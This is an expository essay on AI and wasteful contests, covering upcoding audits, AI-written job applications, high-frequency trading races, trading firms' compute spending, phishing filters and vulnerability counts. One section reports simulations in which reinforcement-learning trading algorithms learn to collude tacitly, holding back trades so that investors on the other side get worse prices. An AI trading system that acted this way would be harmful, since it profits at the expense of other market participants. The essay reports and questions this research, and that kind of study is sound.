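Insurers could instead pay one price for every birth, whatever the secondary diagnoses. Hospitals would then gain nothing from using coding software to find anaemia, but they would lose money on complicated births and might avoid high-risk patients. Paying a fixed amount per patient per year creates a similar problem, so such schemes usually pay more for patients with more diagnoses, which again rewards upcoding. Medicare Advantage pays insurers this way, so they gain from extra diagnoses in that programme while disputing the ones hospitals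 bill for. According to a 2025 report by Medicare's advisory commission, cited by the American Hospital Association, upcoding in the programme contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to insurers.

Dai and colleagues propose random audits that compare scribes' recordings with the notes doctors sign. Auditing a sample costs much less than disputing every claim, but a small sample needs large penalties to deter upcoding. If auditors check one claim in 50, the fine for a false $2,000 code must be about $100,000, which would be harsh for an honest mistake. Auditors could instead apply the sample's error rate to all of a hospital's claims, so the hospital would, on average, repay what it had gained.

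## Job applications written and screened by AI

Employers, like insurers, have to judge claims from people who gain by exaggerating. Applicants know more about their own ability than an employer does, and anyone can write that they are hard-working. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence showed that completing a task can be evidence of ability if the task is easier for strong candidates than for weak ones, because it may then be worth doing only for the strong ones. Economists call such a task a *costly signal*. Spence's main example was education, but a cover letter written for a specific job can work the same way, because someone who understands the job can write it faster.

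### When the signal costs nothing

Suppose ten people apply for a job that is worth $100 more to each of them than their next-best option. Five are strong candidates and five are weak, and a strong candidate's work would be worth $200 more to the employer than a weak one's. Writing a tailored letter takes $5 worth of a strong candidate's time and $20 worth of a weak one's.

Suppose five strong and five weak candidates apply for a job worth $100 to each of them, and a tailored letter costs a strong candidate $5 and a weak one $20. If only the strong candidates write tailored letters, the employer picks one of those five, so each spends $5 for a 1 in 5 chance, worth $20. A weak candidate who also wrote one would have a 1 in 6 chance, worth about $17, which is less than the letter would cost. The weak candidates therefore send generic letters, and the employer always hires a strong candidate.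 If AI writes tailored letters for free, all ten candidates send one and the employer has to pick among them at random.

| | Letters take time | Letters are free |
|---|---|---|
| A strong candidate expects to net | $15 | $10 |
| A weak candidate expects to net | $0 | $10 |
| Chance that the employer hires a strong candidate | 100% | 50% |
| Total spent on letters | $25 | $0 |

The applicants save $25 of writing time, but the employer gets work worth $100 less on average. This contest is only partly zero-sum. One applicant gets the job and nine don't, but society gains when the job goes to a better match, who produces more. If the two groups did the job equally well, free letters would be a pure saving. In this example, the letters do harm overall once the difference in value between the two groups' work exceeds $50.

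AI can also make it more expensive for strong applicants to stand out. Suppose an applicant gains $100 from being judged strong, and each improvement to an application costs a weak candidate $10 and a strong one $5. The strong candidate has to make 10 improvements, for $50, so that the weak one would gain nothing by copying them. If AI cuts the cost of each improvement to $4 for the weak candidate and $3 for the strong one, the strong candidate has to make 25, for $75. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) analyses this case, in which the employer still learns who is strong but the applicants can use up more resources than before. A company selling AI can profit from making its tool better for weak candidates, because strong ones then buy more of it to stand out.

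### What happened on Freelancer.com

On Freelancer.com, employers post short online jobs, and workers apply with a price and a written proposal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. The jobs drew 2.7 million applications. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the site added its own one-click proposal writer in April 2023.

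To measure how well a proposal fitted the job, Galdin and Silbert had a language model answer nine questions about it and score each answer 0, 1 or 2. Five questions were about tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the details and understood the goal. Four were about general quality, such as relevant experience and clear English. They counted the tailoring score double, but set it to zero if the worker had copied more than 96% of the proposal from another of the worker's own proposals. They then scaled the total to run from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the model's scores matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' scores matched each other.

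In the table, the "after" figures for applications cover the whole period since ChatGPT. The others cover jobs posted after 26 March 2024.

| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Applications the employer probably looked at | 12 | 17 |
| Average time spent on an application | 1.5 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| Average fit score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Value to employers of a one-standard-deviation better fit | $25.67 | $14.85 |
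| Rise in chance of a five-star finish per point of fit | 1.7 percentage points | none |

The $25.67 means that a proposal one standard deviation better (about three points) raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67. The later figure understates the drop because scores became more spread out, so a standard deviation covered more points. The value of each point fell from about $9.20 to $3.30.

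Employers had good reason to pay less for fit. Before ChatGPT, workers with better-fitting proposals were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating, but afterwards the link disappeared. The later sample has only 1,659 hires, but that is enough to rule out an effect as large as the earlier one. The time a worker spent on the application still predicted good work almost as well as before. But employers can't see that time, and among proposals written with the site's AI tool, those that took longer had lower fit scores.

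The timing suggests that AI caused these changes. Before ChatGPT was released, three extra points of fit raised the chance of being hired by 30% to 40%. The effect began to shrink after the release and fell to about 10% once the site had its own tool.

### Who gets hired without the signal

To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the site as it was before ChatGPT. Each worker has an ability and a cost c of doing the job, and chooses a price b and an amount of writing effort e. Effort costs e²/(2A), where A is higher for abler workers. A worker keeps writing until the cost of a little more effort equals what it brings in:

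e / A = (b − c) × (rise in the chance of being hired per extra unit of effort).

Suppose two workers would each make $60 from a job, and one more minute of writing would raise either one's chance of getting it by 0.1 percentage points, so that the minute is worth 6 cents to each. If one stops after one minute and the other after three, the model's estimate of A is three times as high for the second. A similar condition for the price gives c. Ability here means whatever makes it easier to put effort into a proposal. The evidence that it also leads to better work is the link with five-star finishes.

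Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers would pay about $52 more for a worker whose ability was one standard deviation higher. The other traits employers could see, such as reputation and country, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Galdin and Silbert then simulated the same market with proposals that took no effort to write and carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Abler workers tended to have higher costs, so they lost out when competition shifted to price.

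The average winning price fell by 5%. Workers' total gains fell by 4%, even though they no longer spent time on proposals. Employers gained less than 1%, because lower pay made up for hiring less able workers. Workers and employers together lost 1%. Most of the effect was therefore a transfer from more able workers to less able ones, and from workers to employers.

The simulation is close to a worst case for the signal itself, since real employers still valued a better fit at $14.85 in 2024 and could look for other evidence. But it leaves out the work of screening, which increases with the number of applications. The jobs were also small, and hiring the wrong person for a permanent position would cost much more.

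### Other tests of AI-written applications

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the first five months of the site's AI tool, using 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs. They compared workers on the paid plans that included the tool with workers who didn't have it. Access raised the overlap in keywords between proposals and job posts by 19%, with the largest gains for workers who had tailored their proposals least. Access also seemed to raise the chance of hearing back from an employer by about 5%, but that result did not hold up in further checks.

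Over the same months, the correlation between tailoring a proposal and hearing back fell by 52%. It also fell for proposals written without the tool, so tailoring helped workers who wrote their own proposals less than before. In simulations for an earlier version of the paper, Cui and colleagues found that workers with AI gained and those without it lost, as happens in the adoption dilemma when only one party adopts.

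They found no change in the total number of hires, in pay or in completed jobs. This doesn't conflict much with Galdin and Silbert, whose simulation produces only 1.5% fewer hires. The simulation mainly changes which workers get the jobs, which totals don't measure.

AI may also improve parts of a letter that employers don't care about. Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, in *Labor Market Signals*, asked 137 students at two Dutch universities to write letters for entry-level jobs at four large companies. They gave some students ChatGPT and blocked it for the others. Recruiters from the companies, who didn't know about the two groups, rated the letters written with ChatGPT more than 0.2 standard deviations higher, and weaker applicants gained the most. But the recruiters were no more likely to invite the students who had used ChatGPT to an interview.

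The recruiters cared most about motivation and clarity. ChatGPT improved the introductions and endings but not the passages on motivation, even though students asked it for help with those passages several times. It cut grammatical mistakes by 39% but used longer words, and the recruiters found the letters no clearer overall. The experiment had 137 participants, so it could have missed a modest rise in interviews. The *Journal of Labor Economics* accepted *Labor market signals* in February 2026, but the students used ChatGPT 3.5 in spring 2024. Newer models may write more convincingly about motivation.

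In a second experiment, 401 recruiters did no better than chance at identifying which cover letters involved AI. When recruiters were told which ones did, they rated the best unaided letters more highly. Strong writers would therefore benefit from proving they had written without AI, but they usually can't. SUFE's *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market* (2026), a summary of the research, says the European Union is discussing mandatory disclosure of AI use in applications. If recruiters can't spot AI, such a rule would depend on applicants' honesty.

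AI can make cover letters more or less useful to employers, depending on which candidates it helps most. Suppose a strong candidate's letter scores 8 and a weak candidate's scores 4. If AI adds 1 point to the strong candidate's score and 4 to the weak candidate's, the scores become 9 and 8, and the employer can barely tell the two apart. If it adds 4 to the strong candidate's score and 1 to the weak candidate's, the scores become 12 and 5, and the employer should want everyone to use AI.

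In Benzell and Fradkin's podcast interview *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, economist Bo Cowgill describes a 2023 experiment he ran with two co-authors. People with experience in data science or consulting wrote pitches for one job in their own field and one in the other field, then improved them with ChatGPT. Evaluators with hiring experience tried to identify the real experts. They were 4% to 9% less accurate when the writers had AI, because weak pitches improved a lot and strong ones only a little. Fradkin objects that the writers were paid survey participants, not real applicants, so the effect may differ in size in actual hiring.

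Cowgill suggests that AI blurs the differences between candidates most when many of them already score near the maximum. A take-home data analysis leaves strong candidates more room to improve, so experts might gain more from AI there than beginners do. This holds only while experts can improve on what AI does alone, and Cowgill acknowledges that AI may already be too good at mathematics for such a test to work in that subject.

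### How employers respond

The growth in applications on Freelancer.com came more from extra people applying than from each person applying more often. The number of different workers per job rose by about three-quarters, and applications per worker by about a quarter. This resembles the raffle model with free entry, where easier preparation draws in more contestants. According to Cui and colleagues, LinkedIn reported a 45% one-year rise in applications in 2025. An executive at the jobs site Indeed, quoted by the recruitment blog SocialTalent, said positions take almost 25% longer to fill than before the pandemic, though that could have many causes.

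Employers can use AI to read the extra applications, but this gives applicants a new way to win without being better candidates. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) compares letters that different models wrote from a CV and a job description, all following the same instructions. AI evaluators preferred some models' letters regardless of the candidate's quality. An applicant who knew which model an employer's software favoured could gain by switching to it, until other applicants did the same.

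AI can also conduct interviews. In *Better Together*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 37,000 applicants for a junior developer position to either a résumé screen or a video interview led by AI, followed by human evaluation. At 20 minutes each, interviewing that many people would take one recruiter more than six years. AI lets employers hear from people whose résumés would have ruled them out. But because AI interviews cost employers almost nothing, employers have little reason to limit how many they hold, even though each one takes up an applicant's time. SocialTalent points out that hiring statistics can miss people who leave when they reach an AI interview.

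Employers can also rely on evidence that AI can't easily produce. After Freelancer.com introduced its tool, the correlation between workers' reputation scores and hearing back from employers rose by 22%. This helps established workers and makes it harder for newcomers to get a first job. In Galdin and Silbert's data, 84% of the workers who applied after ChatGPT's release had never won a job on the site. Referrals probably have a similar effect. They are more credible because employees risk their own reputations when they recommend a friend, but applicants without contacts can't get one.

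Live interviews and supervised tests give a better chance to newcomers who reach that stage. Because these take staff time, employers usually hold them only for a shortlist, and they still need some way to choose it. Interviews and tests may also favour people who perform well under pressure over people who would do the job well.

Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* reports that Galdin suggests employers hire someone for the first 10% of a job before offering the rest. The average winning price on Freelancer.com after ChatGPT's release was about $108, so trying three workers on the first 10% would cost about $22 more than hiring one. If the trial revealed ability perfectly and abilities followed a bell curve, the best of the three would be worth about $44 more on average than a worker picked at random. A trial for a permanent job is easier for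 people who are out of work than for those who would have to leave another job to take part.

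## Trading on speed and on prediction

Traders compete to know more than the people they trade with. When someone buys a share just before good news raises its price, the profit comes from whoever sold too early. But trading also moves prices towards what shares are worth, and investors and companies use those prices to decide where to put money. Whether a trader's research helps anyone else depends largely on how soon people would have learned the same thing anyway.

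### What it is worth to know first

In *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971), Hirshleifer distinguishes *foreknowledge* from *discovery*. Foreknowledge is learning early what will become obvious to everyone, such as next year's weather. Discovery is finding something that would otherwise stay hidden, such as a property of a metal.

In his example of foreknowledge, each person will have 200 units of corn next year if the season is good and 80 if it is bad. People can trade claims on that corn in advance. A claim to one unit in a good season trades for 0.3 units of today's corn, and a claim to one unit in a bad season trades for 0.5.

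One person secretly learns that the season will be good. She sells her claims to 80 units of bad-season corn, which she knows are worthless, for 40 units of today's corn. She trades those 40 units for 133 more units of good-season corn, all of which other people lose. If everyone had heard the news at once, nobody would have bought bad-season claims, and each person would have ended up with the same 200 units as before. The community should therefore pay nothing for the forecast, although any one member would pay a lot to get it first.

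A forecast is useful to the community when people can change what they produce in response. Suppose one unit of corn invested today yields 2.5 extra units in either a good season or a bad one, and the investor has to choose which. At the prices set before the news, everyone prepares for the bad season. Even someone who secretly knows the season will be good does this, because she can sell her worthless claims to bad-season corn to people who don't know better. If the news is public, each person prepares for the good season and gains 2.5 units, while one person who kept it secret would gain 137.5.

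Traders have a reason to share what they know. Someone who has already bought an asset wants the news to come out, because the price then rises. Sharing the news for private profit can also improve other people's decisions.

Discovery is more likely to be worth the resources it uses, but Hirshleifer thought that it could be over-rewarded too. Eli Whitney, who patented the cotton gin in 1794, could have speculated on the prices of cotton and the land it grew on. An inventor who received the full value of an invention and also profited from such trades would be overpaid.

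### How a latency race works

*Latency* is the delay between an event and a trader's response to it. A stock exchange keeps a list of standing offers to buy and sell, called quotes, and handles new messages one at a time in the order they arrive.

Suppose a dealer has posted a quote in London to sell 1,000 shares at £10.00. Share-index futures then jump in Chicago, which means the London shares are now worth £10.02. The dealer sends a message to cancel the quote, while other firms that saw the jump send orders to buy at £10.00. Only the first message to arrive takes effect. If it is a buy order, the firm that sent it gains £20 and the dealer loses £20. If it is the cancellation, nobody trades.

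If a dealer races nine equally fast firms, it loses nine times out of ten. Dealers make up for this by charging a little more when they sell and paying a little less when they buy, so other investors bear the cost. The economists Budish, Cramton and Shim showed in 2015 that the profit comes from the exchange's rules. Even if every firm sees the news at the same instant and has the same equipment, the exchange handles messages one by one, so the firm whose message is handled first gains.

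Firms compete on speed with microwave links between cities, trading programs built into chips, and computers housed next to the exchange's own. All this makes the price accurate only a tiny fraction of a second earlier, which is too short a time for anyone to change an investment because of it, so the firms gain almost pure foreknowledge.

### Races on the London Stock Exchange

The race for trading speed is probably the best measured of all the arms races. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2021), Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill used 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, covering 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015. The UK's financial regulator, where two of them worked, had required the exchange to hand over the data.

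Ordinary market data show trades and changes to quotes, but not failed attempts. The messages between trading firms and the exchange also include the exchange's replies to firms that were too late. If one firm buys a share at £10.00 and, a few microseconds (millionths of a second) later, the exchange tells another firm that its order for the same share at the same price has failed, the two were almost certainly racing.

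| | Result |
|---|---|
| Races per day in each FTSE 100 share | 537, about one a minute |
| Winner's most common lead over the first loser | 5 to 10 microseconds |
| Share of FTSE 100 trading volume that takes place in races | 22% |
| Average profit from a race | about £2 |
| Races won by the top six firms | 82% |
| Races lost by the top six firms | 87% |
| Prize in UK shares | about £60 million a year |
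| Prize in shares worldwide | about $5 billion a year |

Some races last longer, and the average is 79 microseconds, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* (2021). Even so, a lead of a few microseconds usually wins the whole prize, which makes the contest far more decisive than the raffle model. Luck plays a small part, since in about 4% of races the first loser's message reached the exchange before the winner's, but random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order.

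An investor who trades £1 million of shares pays a little over £300 to trade immediately, and about £53 of that covers the cost of races. Aquilina and colleagues therefore estimate that ending the races would make immediate trading 17% cheaper. They calculated this from the profits in races and did not observe an exchange that had ended them. The saving would matter to large funds, but few households would notice it in their pensions.

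The worldwide figure is extrapolated from nine weeks of trading in one city. It ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how close in time two messages must be to count as a race, and it leaves out bonds, currencies and futures. It measures the prize, which is a transfer, rather than what firms spend on microwave links and engineers to win it.

Today's AI contributes little to these races. The data are from 2015, and the opportunities are, in the study's words, "mechanical and obvious", so a simple program can take them if it is fast enough.

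### Batch auctions

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed *frequent batch auctions*. The exchange would collect orders over a short interval and then match them all at a single price, instead of handling them one by one.

If auctions are held every tenth of a second, a firm that is 5 microseconds faster than the dealer benefits only when news arrives in the last 5 microseconds before an auction, which happens about once in 20,000 times. Otherwise the dealer has time to cancel the old quote. If the quote is still there, the other firms have to outbid each other for it. Nine firms that all know the shares are worth £10.02 will push the price up to about £10.02, so the dealer loses almost nothing. Traders can still profit from knowing something the others don't.

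Exchanges have reasons not to adopt this. They sell space next to their computers and fast data feeds, which would be worth less without the races. They might also lose some of the fifth of trading volume that takes place in races. One exchange acting alone would achieve little, because US shares trade on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues, and firms would still need fast links to the others. Aquilina and colleagues add that the firms making billions from speed have a strong incentive to keep the current rules. Regulators in several countries have investigated high-speed trading without agreeing on a remedy, though they have ruled on several exchanges' proposals for "speed bumps", which briefly delay some orders.

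The main defence of fast traders is that they supply liquidity by posting many of the quotes other people trade on. Trading became much cheaper as computers replaced people on trading floors, but most of the fall in costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds.

The London data also weaken the defence for races. The top six firms took about 80% of the liquidity in races and supplied only 42% of it, so on balance they were trading against other people's old quotes. Both fast and slow dealers lost money on quotes that others hit in a race and made modest profits on their other quotes. Batch auctions would remove those losses, which could make supplying liquidity more attractive, even for the fastest firms.

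### Computing power for prediction

Trading firms are now also spending heavily on machine learning to predict prices. In April 2026, Jane Street, a trading firm with about 3,500 employees, committed about $6 billion to AI computing from the cloud provider CoreWeave, according to a joint announcement (CoreWeave, 2026). The Next Web's *Jane Street signs $13bn five-year AI cloud deal with Crusoe* describes a second contract worth roughly $13 billion. That figure comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources, and neither company has confirmed it.

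The second contract alone would cost $2.6 billion a year, about half the estimated worldwide prize for speed in share trading. Jane Street can afford that, as it made $39.6 billion in trading revenue in 2025, according to 杨's *报道：Jane Street拟自建数据中心以应对算力短缺*, a Chinese article based on Bloomberg's reporting. The firm runs tens of thousands of GPUs and expects to have hundreds of thousands. It is looking for 100 to 200 megawatts of new data-centre capacity to train models for tasks such as predicting asset prices. Part of its revenue is payment for acting as a dealer, so the total doesn't show how much it earns from predicting better than others.

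Its rivals are expanding too. McMurray's *The GPU and compute stacks of major quant trading firms, ranked* collects figures from the firms' websites and job advertisements. XTX Markets claims over 25,000 GPUs, up from 20,000 in 2024, and Hudson River Trading says its GPU fleet is larger than those of most national laboratories. Firms make these claims partly to attract recruits, so they may be exaggerated. Firms are also still spending on speed. PYMNTS's *Wintermute Eyes $1 Billion AI Investment in Shift From Crypto* (2026) reports that Wintermute, a London firm, plans to put $1 billion into high-frequency trading and AI data centres.

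The contest also takes up researchers' time. Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds expand AI research investment amid intensifying talent war* cites recruiters' estimates that people with new doctorates in machine learning earn $450,000 to $650,000 in their first year at these firms. Former Google DeepMind scientists have moved to Jump Trading and Citadel Securities, while people from other trading firms have gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. The pay is a transfer, but society loses whatever the scientists would have produced elsewhere.

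### Whether better predictions help anyone else

In the CoreWeave announcement, Jane Street says its models "help make markets more efficient". Hirshleifer's distinction raises the questions of how much earlier the models make prices accurate and whether anyone can use the extra time.

McMurray says firms train their own language models to find signals in messy data, including satellite images. A model might work out from pictures of car parks that a retailer's sales are falling, two months before the retailer reports them. If the share price drops straight away, investors have two months to put their money somewhere better. Another model might read the retailer's report in one second when other traders need a minute. The price would then be right 59 seconds sooner, which would change hardly any decisions about opening or closing shops, but this model might still make more money than the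 first.

Jane Street holds some positions for hours or weeks and others much more briefly, so it probably uses its models for both speed and prediction. Trump Media offers a purer case of foreknowledge with a service that gives faster access to Donald Trump's posts. In a Hedgeweek poll, only 7.5% of fund managers said they would consider paying $100,000 a month for it. The others thought it too expensive for such an unreliable signal.

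Firms can also spend too much on prediction because each believes its own models are the best. In Hirshleifer's example, a horse race costs $100 to run, but knowing which horse is fastest is worth $5 to society. No owner would pay $100 alone for an expected gain of $90, but several owners will share the cost if each is sure their own horse is the fastest, even though they can't all be right.

Trading firms keep their models secret, so outsiders know much more about how much the firms spend than about how that spending affects prices. Researchers could test whether prices now respond faster to long or badly written company reports, which language models should help with most. To show a wider benefit, they would also need evidence that companies' investment decisions had improved.

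### Algorithms that learn to hold back

Competition between informed traders makes prices accurate, because each tries to buy or sell before the others. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth $10 more than its price. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price. If they compete, each buys about 3,333 shares and makes $11,111, and the price rises by $6.67. If each bought only 2,500, each would make $12,500, but the price would rise by only $5. The extra profit would come from people who sold too cheaply.

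Holding back is hard to sustain, because a trader whose rival buys 2,500 earns the most, about $14,060, by buying 3,750. But Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* that learning algorithms can end up holding back without communicating.

They simulated a market in which several algorithms know what an asset is worth and trade it alongside less informed investors, with a new asset each round. The algorithms use *Q-learning*, a form of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table of how profitable every size of trade has been in every situation, and after each trade it updates one entry:

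new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate for the next situation).

α is the weight on the latest result, and ρ is the weight on future profits. The algorithm usually picks the trade with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random, which it does less often over time.

In markets with little random trading, the algorithms learn a strategy that works like a threat. They trade cautiously as long as the last price moved only moderately, and after a large move they all trade aggressively for a while. An algorithm that trades aggressively while the others are cautious moves the price and sets off a round of competition that costs it money. When there is a lot of random trading, prices are too noisy for this strategy to work, and the algorithms trade cautiously because of a flaw in how they learn.

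To illustrate the flaw, suppose α is 0.5, future profits are ignored, and an aggressive trade earns $10 on average while a cautious one earns $8. If an aggressive trade loses $10, the algorithm's estimate of what such trades earn falls from $10 to $0, so it switches to cautious trades and rarely checks again. If the trade earns $30 instead, the estimate rises to $20, but the algorithm keeps making aggressive trades and the estimate soon returns to about $10. Because the algorithm corrects overestimates more readily than underestimates, it becomes biased toward cautious trades. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", and it raises all the algorithms' profits.

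Under both mechanisms, more collusion made prices less accurate and trading more expensive for others. Colluding traders would still pay for their data and computers, whereas a truce in most other contests would save resources. Each algorithm has direct alignment, since it makes money for its owner.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires agreement or intent. This matters in law, because competition authorities usually look for evidence of communication, but the investors on the other side of the trades get the same bad price either way. Dou and colleagues accept that some economists would not count the learning flaw as collusion.

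A bigger reason for caution is that all of these results come from simulations. Dou and colleagues chose Q-learning partly because it is simple and easy to interpret, and trading firms' systems may behave differently. A firm's staff might also notice that its algorithm had stopped using a profitable strategy after some unlucky results, and retrain it. Nasdaq already uses reinforcement learning in a type of order that US regulators have approved, but the study has no evidence that real trading algorithms collude.

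## Spam and hacking against defence

Spammers and hackers, unlike traders, harm people who want nothing to do with them. Society would be best off if nobody attacked and nobody had to defend. But once there are attackers, defence is worth paying for, as protection against thieves is in Tullock's example.

Suppose a hacker can spend $10 for an even chance of stealing $100 from a shop, and a break-in also costs the shop $200 in repairs and lost business. The shop expects to lose $150. A $40 security system cuts the hacker's chance of success to 8%. The hacker would then expect to steal only $8 for the $10 spent, so he gives up. The system costs society $40, but without it society would expect to lose $110, which is the hacker's $10 plus an even chance of $200 in damage. The stolen $100 is not counted because it is a transfer from the shop to the hacker.

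If AI then cuts the cost of an attack to $1, the hacker comes back, and the shop has to push an attack's chance of success below 1% to make it unprofitable again. The lower cost brings in attackers whom the old cost had kept out, whereas in the raffle model the contestants were already competing, so cheaper effort left total spending unchanged.

### What spam cost before AI

*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year. Spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, so spam cost others about $100 for each dollar it brought in. The true ratio was probably higher, because the costs cover only the US while the revenue is global. The working-paper version (2012) puts the ratio at three times that of car theft and at least 100 times that of pollution from cars.

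Most of this cost comes from screening. In *The economics of spam*, Hern (2012) lists the time people waste on junk, the real messages they miss, the price of filters, and email servers with more than five times the capacity they would otherwise need. Rao and Reiley add that the total would have been much higher if firms had not invested in filters.

Spammers sent about 100 billion emails a day, according to Conversable Economist's *The Economics of Spam* (2012), and email providers blocked most of them before anyone saw them. Each million emails earned the spammers about $5.50 and cost Americans about $550. Schneier on Security's *The Economics of Spam* reports similar revenue for a spam network that researchers infiltrated, where almost 350 million emails led to 28 sales worth $2,732, or about $7.80 per million emails.

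With revenue this low, even a tiny cost would put many spammers out of business. A charge of a thousandth of a cent per email comes to $10 per million, which is more than the emails earned. *All the Spammers in the World May Only Make $200 Million*, a 2012 article copied on dotat.at, says Rao and Reiley's preferred remedy was to raise spammers' costs at key points in their business.

AI probably helps senders of this kind of spam very little, since sending it was already almost free. It should help more with fraud that depends on a convincing message to one person, because someone used to have to spend time writing each message.

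### AI-written phishing and AI filters

*Phishing* means sending messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money. There are few reliable counts of how much of it AI writes. *SoK* (2025), a survey of phishing written by language models, cites several studies that test detectors. Such tests can show how well a detector works on a set of examples, but not how many AI-written messages reach real inboxes. Using a detector to count those messages would also run into the problems that researchers had with court complaints.

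There is better evidence on filters. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) tested three general-purpose models on emails in four languages.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing caught, English | 88.9% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Genuine emails flagged, English | 2.4% | 10.0% | 24.1% |
| Genuine emails flagged, Chinese | 17.1% | 14.1% | 44.7% |
| Genuine emails flagged, Hindi | 24.7% | 14.1% | 41.2% |
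| Genuine emails flagged, Bangla | 30.6% | 12.9% | 44.1% |

The percentages imply that the English test had only nine phishing emails and 170 genuine ones, so the difference between 88.9% and 100% is one email. The false alarms are more informative. If one email in 1,000 is phishing, even the model with the fewest false alarms in English would flag more than 25 genuine emails for each phishing email it caught. All three models raised more false alarms in the other languages. Newer models probably do better, and email providers can combine a model's classification with other evidence, such as whether the recipient has written to the sender before.

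### Why defence can raise the attacker's return

A filter loses some of its value when attackers learn to get past it. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, adds this effect to the raffle model. The attacker chooses an amount of AI, a, and the defender chooses an amount d. The chance of a breach is

q = q₀h / (q₀h + (1 − q₀)(1 + δds)).

Here q₀ is the chance of a breach when neither side uses AI, and h, which starts at 1 and rises with a, is how much the attacker's AI strengthens attacks. The protection from each unit of the defender's AI is δ, which falls as a rises because attackers direct their AI against the defences they meet. Bono calls this loss of protection the *adversarial discount*. Finally, s is how much information about attacks the defender can collect and use.

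Bono then defines the *arms race ratio*, R, as the rise in the chance of a breach from a little more attacking AI, divided by the fall from a little more defensive AI. When R is below 1, an extra unit does more for the defender than for the attacker. Writing h′ and δ′ for the changes in h and δ per unit of a,

R = h′(1 + δds) / (hδs) + |δ′|d / δ.

The part with h′ comes from stronger attacks, and the part with δ′ comes from weaker defences. The δ′ part is zero when the defender has no AI to weaken, and it grows as d grows.

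In the table's example, q₀ is 20%, the attacker has not yet used any AI, and h′ = 0.5, δ = 1, δ′ = −1 and s = 1. Each return is the percentage-point change in the chance of a breach per unit of extra AI.

| Defender's AI | Chance of breach | Attacker's return | Defender's return | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 8.0 | 16.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 14.3% | 10.2 | 8.2 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 11.1% | 9.9 | 4.9 | 2 |
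| 4 | 4.8% | 5.9 | 0.9 | 6.5 |

The defender's first half-unit makes a breach less likely but raises the attacker's return from 8.0 to 10.2 points. If attacking AI could not weaken defences, the return would have fallen to 6.1. With more defence, the attacker's return falls because so few attacks succeed. R keeps rising, which means that each further unit adds less protection. The defender's money is still not wasted, because four units cut the chance of a breach by about three-quarters.

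Most organisations have to protect many things at once, such as email, laptops and cloud accounts. Before either side has any AI, the ratio is

R₀ = αN^ρ / (δ₀s(1 + γ(N − 1))),

where α and δ₀ are the starting values of h′ and δ, and N is the number of things to protect. The exponent ρ measures how much the defender's attention thins out as N grows, and γ measures how far a warning from one place helps to protect the others. With the numbers above, R₀ is 0.5 for one target. For ten targets and fully divided attention (ρ = 1), it is 5 if warnings don't carry over at all (γ = 0), 0.91 if γ is 0.5, and 0.5 again if they carry over completely.

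Warnings can also help other organisations, but a firm that shares one gets only a small part of the benefit. Bono therefore argues that firms share too little. They may also spend too much on their own protection. If a hacker always robs the weaker of two shops, each shop will pay to be slightly stronger than the other, and the hacker will still rob one of them. Bono acknowledges that this argument goes beyond the formal model, which has only one defender. The paper has no data from which to estimate R for any real organisation.

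### How many flaws people find and how many attackers use

Removing a flaw from software may be a better investment than detecting attacks, since attackers can't use a flaw that is no longer there. AI has made flaws much easier to find. Public databases give each known flaw a numbered record called a CVE. In *100.000 CVEs*, Cornelißen (2026) reports that VulnCheck, a firm that sells data on flaws, had counted 100,222 new CVEs by 13 November 2026. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning. Both counts were already more than twice the total of 48,150 for all of 2025.

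*Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that VulnCheck believes researchers found most of the year's flaws with AI's help. Some of the growth in recorded flaws comes from changes in record-keeping. *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (Help Net Security, 2026), whose forecast was far too low, reports that VulnCheck and the software platform GitHub had expanded their cataloguing and added old records.

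Attackers use only a few of these flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found the first evidence of attacks on 495 flaws in the first half of the year. That is equal to 1.4% of the number published, down from 1.9% a year earlier. The share fell because the number of published flaws grew. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within a month of publication, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025 (VulnCheck, 2026). Zero Day Clock (2026), a public scoreboard, does not calculate such a share because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which raises the number of recorded flaws but not of attacks.

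Google's researchers found a clearer rise in attacks. They counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (2026). The 2026 pace is about two-thirds higher, but the number of recorded flaws rose faster.

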